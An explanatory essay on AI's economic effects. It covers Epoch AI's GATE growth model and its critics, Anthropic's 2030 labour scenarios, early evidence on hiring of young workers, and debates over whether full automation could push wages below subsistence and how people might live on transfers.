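In *AI and explosive growth redux*, a follow-up for Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI has automated 50 to 70% of tasks.

The production formula shows how such modest automation can have this effect. If AI went from doing 10% of tasks to 30% in two years and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about half, or 23% a year, even without more capital. Growth is fast in GATE mainly because automation is fast, and the speed of automation depends on assumptions with little evidence behind them. The table lists the most important ones.

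| Assumption | Default | Range users can choose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | An earlier forecast that used the brain and evolution as reference points |
| Part of the distance to that level over which automation happens | 55% | 40 to 80% | Judgement, from what *GATE* calls weak evidence |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5 to 20% | Past spending on computing, and a study of US automation |
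| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Estimates for capital and labour |

The 2027 forecast is almost certainly wrong. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so growth would have to increase more than sevenfold. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the figure extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a 2025 episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Mismeasurement could explain little of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, official US figures miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, but this lowers measured growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

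The forecast for investment was even further off. GATE's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. In the United States, the centre of the boom, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. GATE's omission of robots seems a likelier explanation for much of the difference. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and GATE's planner expects to replace all of that labour with chips and software. An investor who also had to pay for robots, and wait until they worked, would spend far less on AI.

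Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, and recommends using them to understand the general dynamics of automation. Two people who worked on GATE expect much slower change than the default run projects. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil, who started the project, expects AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expects 10 to 15.

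### Adding obstacles

To make the model less aggressive, Epoch AI added three optional obstacles:

- **Spillovers from research.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In the variant that Potlogea and Ho report, the planner acts as if research were a tenth as productive as it really is.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and learn otherwise only when AI gets past that point.
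- **Workers who can't move.** People whose tasks AI takes over never find other work, so the remaining tasks stay as short of labour as before.

With all three obstacles included in the model, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation. The first two obstacles together reduce initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, almost entirely because of uncertainty.

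This robustness is less reassuring for a world without capable robots. If about 34% of tasks are remote, AI that has automated 40% of tasks must already be doing some physical work. The investors fear that automation will stop at 30%. That is close to what would happen if AI mastered computer work and robots lagged behind, but in GATE automation always continues past 30%.

Epoch AI also warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. For instance, once AI can do every human task, GATE's planner stops training new AI models, because GATE assigns no value to AI that can do things people can't.

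### Criticisms of the model

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of technology, especially the distinction between software that improves every chip and hardware that improves only new ones. Golub's main concern was the fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI system that helps an experienced professional today might supervise or replace that person later, so how people and AI work together will change during the period the model covers. Golub thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if the elasticity could change. *GATE* acknowledges this limitation, as well as Golub's point that people may find new tasks as AI takes over old ones.

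Benzell and Fradkin also object to GATE's use of one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. They point out that nobody knows how well trimming a hedge can substitute for driving a bus, and that a few tasks that nothing else can replace could hold back the whole economy. They think full automation would require replacing most of today's physical capital, which would be slow. Even at the most pessimistic settings GATE allows, Benzell got growth of 10% a year within a decade, which suggests that the model's structure rules out a slow transition.

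Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE is also criticized as too conservative by some AI researchers, because in the model general productivity never improves and AI can't rapidly redesign itself. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding more bottlenecks would force the model to give a particular answer. This is a fair reason not to add obstacles just to lower the growth rate, but it doesn't justify leaving out robots, which are a known requirement for a large share of work.

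*GATE* also leaves out legal limits on automation and social resistance to it. A country may require a human judge or doctor long after AI can do the job, and customers may prefer a person. *GATE* mentions licensing rules for lawyers and judges as something to include in a later version. Such rules would probably matter most during the transition, when they could keep AI out of jobs it can already do and so delay the growth that funds further investment.

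### Why mainstream estimates are much lower

Most economists expect far smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, and the OECD has estimated that it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points.

Much of the gap comes from how many tasks each side expects AI to take over. Estimates like Acemoglu's multiply the share of tasks that AI will affect within a decade by the savings on each task, and both numbers are fairly small. GATE's formula also gives modest growth when the share is small. If AI took over 5% of tasks and all the displaced workers moved to other tasks, output would rise by at most 9% before any increase in capital, which is less than one percentage point a year over ten years.

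GATE also includes a feedback loop in which the extra output from automation pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks. In a typical mainstream estimate, AI lowers the cost of some work only once. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* adds that most economists leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, whereas research on explosive growth often examines what happens when AI can do every task.

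GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, so it can't be used to settle which side is right about the number of tasks. It does show that high growth follows fairly easily from that assumption. Potlogea and Ho reach a similarly moderate conclusion, that people who are almost certain explosive growth will happen, or almost certain it won't, are overconfident.

### Broad automation or automated research

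In GATE, growth comes from AI doing work that people already do. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett disagree with the many leaders of AI companies who expect the greatest benefits to come from AI doing scientific research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth more.

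They add that research is hard to automate. Of the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that just six need only abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, using laboratory equipment or directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many more routine jobs.

AI research could be an exception, because AI that improves its own algorithms might then improve them even faster. Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of chips for experiments would probably stop this process early. If researchers and experiments can replace each other only as well as labour and capital do in US manufacturing (an elasticity of substitution of 0.7), the process would end before software became ten times more efficient.

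*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that AI research may be automated early. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them would be worthwhile even if the AI were expensive to run. One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, so the AI wouldn't have to be reliable. Little regulation stands in the way, and AI companies know this work better than any other. Automated research could also improve chips, which would ease the shortage that Erdil and Barnett expect. Even if general automation adds more to GDP, the reply argues, automating research on AI, chips and weapons could do more for a country's power.

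The historical share of growth is weak evidence of what millions of automated researchers could achieve, because it comes from a time when researchers were scarce. They might achieve less than one would expect from their numbers, because progress could depend on how well they can divide up their work and combine the results, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. Erdil and Barnett's commercial interest as founders of Mechanize is also relevant, because their essay advises AI companies that automating ordinary office work will be more profitable than automating advanced research.

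## What happens to wages and jobs

Forecasts about pay and jobs often fail to distinguish between a situation in which AI can do remote work but people still do the physical work, and full automation, in which machines can do both. An electrician's pay could rise a great deal while AI replaces only office workers, then collapse once robots can wire a house.

### Pay while people still do the physical work

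In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Applied to Barnett's production function in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, this gives a simple rule. Pay for one kind of work, relative to its starting level, is:

(output ÷ amount of that work)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The table applies the rule to Barnett's example, in which remote labour increases a thousandfold and half of the displaced workers move to physical jobs. Output and the amount of each kind of work all start at 1. The last column adds a fixed amount of ordinary capital, with the same exponent as in GATE (0.35). The calculations are illustrative, not forecasts.

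| Elasticity | Pay for physical work | Pay for remote tasks | Pay for physical work if capital is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | Almost zero | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 9.7 times | 0.01 times | 4.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 0.70 times | 0.55 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 0.89 times | 0.23 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the people who do physical work receive nearly all of the economy's income, and those who can only do remote tasks earn almost nothing. Physical workers make up 83% of the original workforce and share 1.9 times the original output, so each earns about 2.3 times as much as before.

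At an elasticity of 10, pay for remote tasks falls by only 11%, because extra remote work stays useful even when it is abundant. Physical workers earn 1.7 times as much as before, but output rises about 300-fold, so their share of income drops from 66% to about 0.5%. Almost all the rest goes to the AI's owners. Physical workers do best between these extremes, where output grows a lot and their work is still hard to replace.

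The figures in the middle columns rest on an unstated assumption that capital grows in line with output. At an elasticity of 10, that means 300 times as many buildings and machines. If capital didn't grow at all, pay for physical work would fall by about three-quarters instead of rising. The actual change would be somewhere between these two results, and a shortage of land would push pay down in the same way.

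The example also leaves out robots and the difficulty of changing jobs, which can require years of retraining or a long search. If robots start to automate physical work within some years, as the evidence on their prices and abilities suggests, an accountant who retrains as an electrician might earn the higher pay only briefly.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes two of these missing pieces, the slow growth of capital and the difficulty of changing jobs. Its model, built at Anthropic, divides American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, and AI affects only the cognitive group. The model has no advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5, as in Barnett's pessimistic case.

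The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely employers use it, and how often it replaces people rather than helping them. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Pay and output in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
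| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Cognitive workers fare worst in the scenario with the fastest growth. In this extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks they did in 2025 and creates no new ones for them. The share of income going to all workers falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so together they earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

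How much of the damage is unemployment depends on how quickly pay adjusts. By default, the gap between cognitive workers' actual pay and the level at which everyone could find work halves each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, it would end up 42% lower, but unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would end up 3% higher, with unemployment at 24%.

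Changing occupations is hard even in normal times. Among unemployed sales and office workers who find a job, 28% find it outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. The extreme scenario assumes such moves become much harder because many people would be looking at the same time for jobs that don't yet exist.

The supply of capital matters as much here as in the simpler example. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up anywhere from 9% lower to 30% higher than without AI, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

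Some of the model's simplifications probably make the outcome look too mild. In the model, a displaced manager who becomes a builder immediately earns a builder's full pay, whereas in the past displaced workers have typically taken new jobs at 10 to 20% less. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce. The model ignores the fall in spending when many people lose their incomes, which could put others out of work.

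According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading.

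### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records from ADP. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

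Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has barely changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks rather than to help with them, and in work that relies on textbook knowledge and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown in work that relies on knowledge gained through practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Still, the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates, and it has kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

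Evidence on unemployment is more mixed. In March 2026 Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, compared with workers whose jobs showed almost no AI use. The test could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Young people became about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

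*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 study by Barış Kaymak for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially for young workers.

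These studies cover different periods and don't all measure exposure the same way, so they may not contradict each other. Kaymak also finds that exposed workers aren't losing their jobs faster but are taking longer to find new ones, which fits the fall in hiring in the ADP data. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Terminations had fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively was no different from that at other firms.

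Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They did find some sign of higher unemployment where more of the work can be done remotely. This is consistent with AI replacing remote workers, but SIEPR describes another possible reason, which is that employers with remote jobs have come to prefer experienced people because new staff learn more slowly when they work from home.

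AI has probably begun to reduce hiring of young people in some office jobs, but there is no sign yet of the collapse in remote pay that the simple example gives at low elasticities. That is unsurprising, since AI still fails most remote projects. Employers also tend to stop hiring before they cut pay, so any effect on pay may appear later.

### Why full automation could push wages below subsistence

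Once machines can do every task, physical workers lose the scarcity that protects them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages below the lowest level on which a person can stay alive. AGI here means technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any new jobs.

The argument starts from the same form of production function as GATE, with labour (L), capital (K) and general productivity (A):

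Y = A × L^a × K^b

In this formula the wage equals a × Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker. If AI can do everything people can, AI workers count as part of L. The wage then falls whenever the number of workers, human and artificial, grows faster than output.

Barnett thinks this could happen quickly because AI workers are easier to multiply than most capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would take a huge effort. If a = 0.65 and b = 0.35, and labour grows a thousandfold while capital grows tenfold, output per worker and the wage both fall by about 80%.

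Technical progress could prevent the fall in wages. In this example, general productivity would have to rise fivefold to keep the wage unchanged. AI could help by doing research, and it could also speed up the construction of factories and roads. For these reasons, Barnett thinks wages could plausibly stay level or rise for many years after AGI.

Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because progress must eventually slow. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would then become the limiting inputs, as land was before the Industrial Revolution. Wages in that era could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labour became scarce again. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so their numbers could keep growing at wages on which no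 person could survive.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are personal guesses rather than results from the model, and they also allow for laws protecting human workers, customers who prefer people and a reluctance to let AI run things.

People would always have a comparative advantage in something, as is often said in reply, but this doesn't protect their wages. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write ten reports but the person could write only one, so it makes sense for the person to cook. But if an hour of the machine's time costs $1, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for a meal that takes them an hour to cook.

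*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same result for a whole economy. In the long run, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Wages could still be high if replacing a person takes a lot of computing power and computing power has many other profitable uses.

Stanford economist Phil Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that theory alone can't determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages. It would greatly increase output but greatly reduce labour's share of it, and the wage depends on which effect is larger. Wages reliably fall if machines are near-perfect substitutes for people and a fixed input such as land limits production. Without such an input, perfect substitution might leave wages unchanged, and if people still complement machines even slightly, wages could rise.

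Wages could also fall even if land isn't scarce. If fully automated production becomes profitable enough, investors will move capital into it and away from the tools and buildings that make workers productive. Trammell thinks this effect could be important.

The land effect, however, looks weak at first. Trammell notes that natural resources receive only a small share of income today. If that share were 5% and stayed there, multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand would lower wages by only about 29%, which modest technical progress would offset. Wages would fall below subsistence only if land or energy took a far larger share of income, or if capital lagged far behind AI. Either is possible, but Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance of such wages by 2045 seems high, since it also requires full automation well before then.

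Optimists disagree with this account entirely. Jason Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, expects AI to give people far more power to do what they want. Critics who share this outlook object that Barnett treats AI as extra labour. They argue that AI is capital, like the power loom, and that more capital has historically raised wages. They expect people to move up into managing AI workers, and eventually to live as owners rather than employees.

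Wages can still fall if AI is counted as capital. Trammell's model treats robots as capital throughout and allows for this outcome. Looms raised wages because they needed weavers to run them, but under full automation machines run without workers. The optimists have a stronger case about the transition, which legal limits, customers' preferences and a low tolerance for mistakes could slow. They are also right that low wages needn't mean poverty, and Barnett agrees.

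### Living without wages

In *Life after work*, an essay for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would be much better off after full automation even if wages collapsed, because they would live on investments, rents and government transfers instead. As a precedent, they cite the decline of child labour once machines had made families rich enough to do without it. They also note that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35% today.

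They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, have a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, AI and robots would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and all of humanity would live like Qatari citizens.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. The payments would take about 13% of that larger economy, compared with the roughly 9% of GDP the government now spends on Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes.

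An obvious objection is that many people own little or no capital. Barnett and colleagues reply that even small holdings would be enough in a much richer world, but this is doubtful. If $20,000 in savings grew tenfold along with output, it would become $200,000, which would yield $10,000 a year at a 5% return. Higher returns or much cheaper goods would help, but people with few assets would still depend mainly on transfers.

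The essay concedes that people with almost no capital could lead "dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but considers the risk small for citizens of high-income democracies, a group that excludes most of the world's population. Qatar is an uncomfortable example because it shares its wealth generously with citizens but much less so with other residents. A poor country with no AI industry would have little to tax.

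Trammell offers the best argument for expecting generous transfers. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly because heavy taxes discourage them from working. Robots don't need an incentive to work, so full automation could lead to so much redistribution that incomes become more equal. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of 9% of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers in their extreme scenario. But they know of no precedent for transfers that large in response to new technology, and workers who lost out to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

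The deepest disagreement is about political power. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that work is most people's main source of bargaining power, which a basic income wouldn't replace. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that once capital matters more than people, today's distribution of power could become permanent. Barnett and colleagues respond that the rich have less political influence than people think. They argue that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that the rich would already have abolished progressive taxes and welfare programmes if they could.

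That evidence comes from a world in which the rich and the government need workers. In *AI & Jobs*, a response to Mechanize, Anton Leicht argues that welfare systems rest partly on this need and partly on shared experience. People accept paying for the unemployed because they work too and could lose their own jobs. Leicht expects existing institutions to cope well at first, then weaken over the years as a small group of owners starts to wonder why it is supporting everyone else. By then the majority could no longer strike to get the old arrangements back. Leicht adds that this support might be cut even if it cost little, since the United States cut its foreign aid, which was a tiny part of the budget.

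Leicht concedes that redistribution has kept growing even as armies came to depend less on mass recruitment, a change that also reduced ordinary people's leverage. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they can't strike but they vote, and they receive some of the largest transfers in every rich democracy. However, pensioners have usually paid in during their working lives, and most voters expect to become pensioners themselves. A generation that had never worked would have a weaker claim on both counts.

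Leicht concludes that automation shouldn't move faster than institutions can adapt. This holds even for someone who finds the optimistic case more likely, because a mistake would be hard to reverse. That difficulty also makes the period before capable robots arrive especially important. If physical work is the bottleneck, the people who build power plants and maintain data centres will have more bargaining power than they do now. Workers may never have as much leverage again, so that would be the time to secure lasting rights to a share of the income from AI, for example through broad public ownership of capital.
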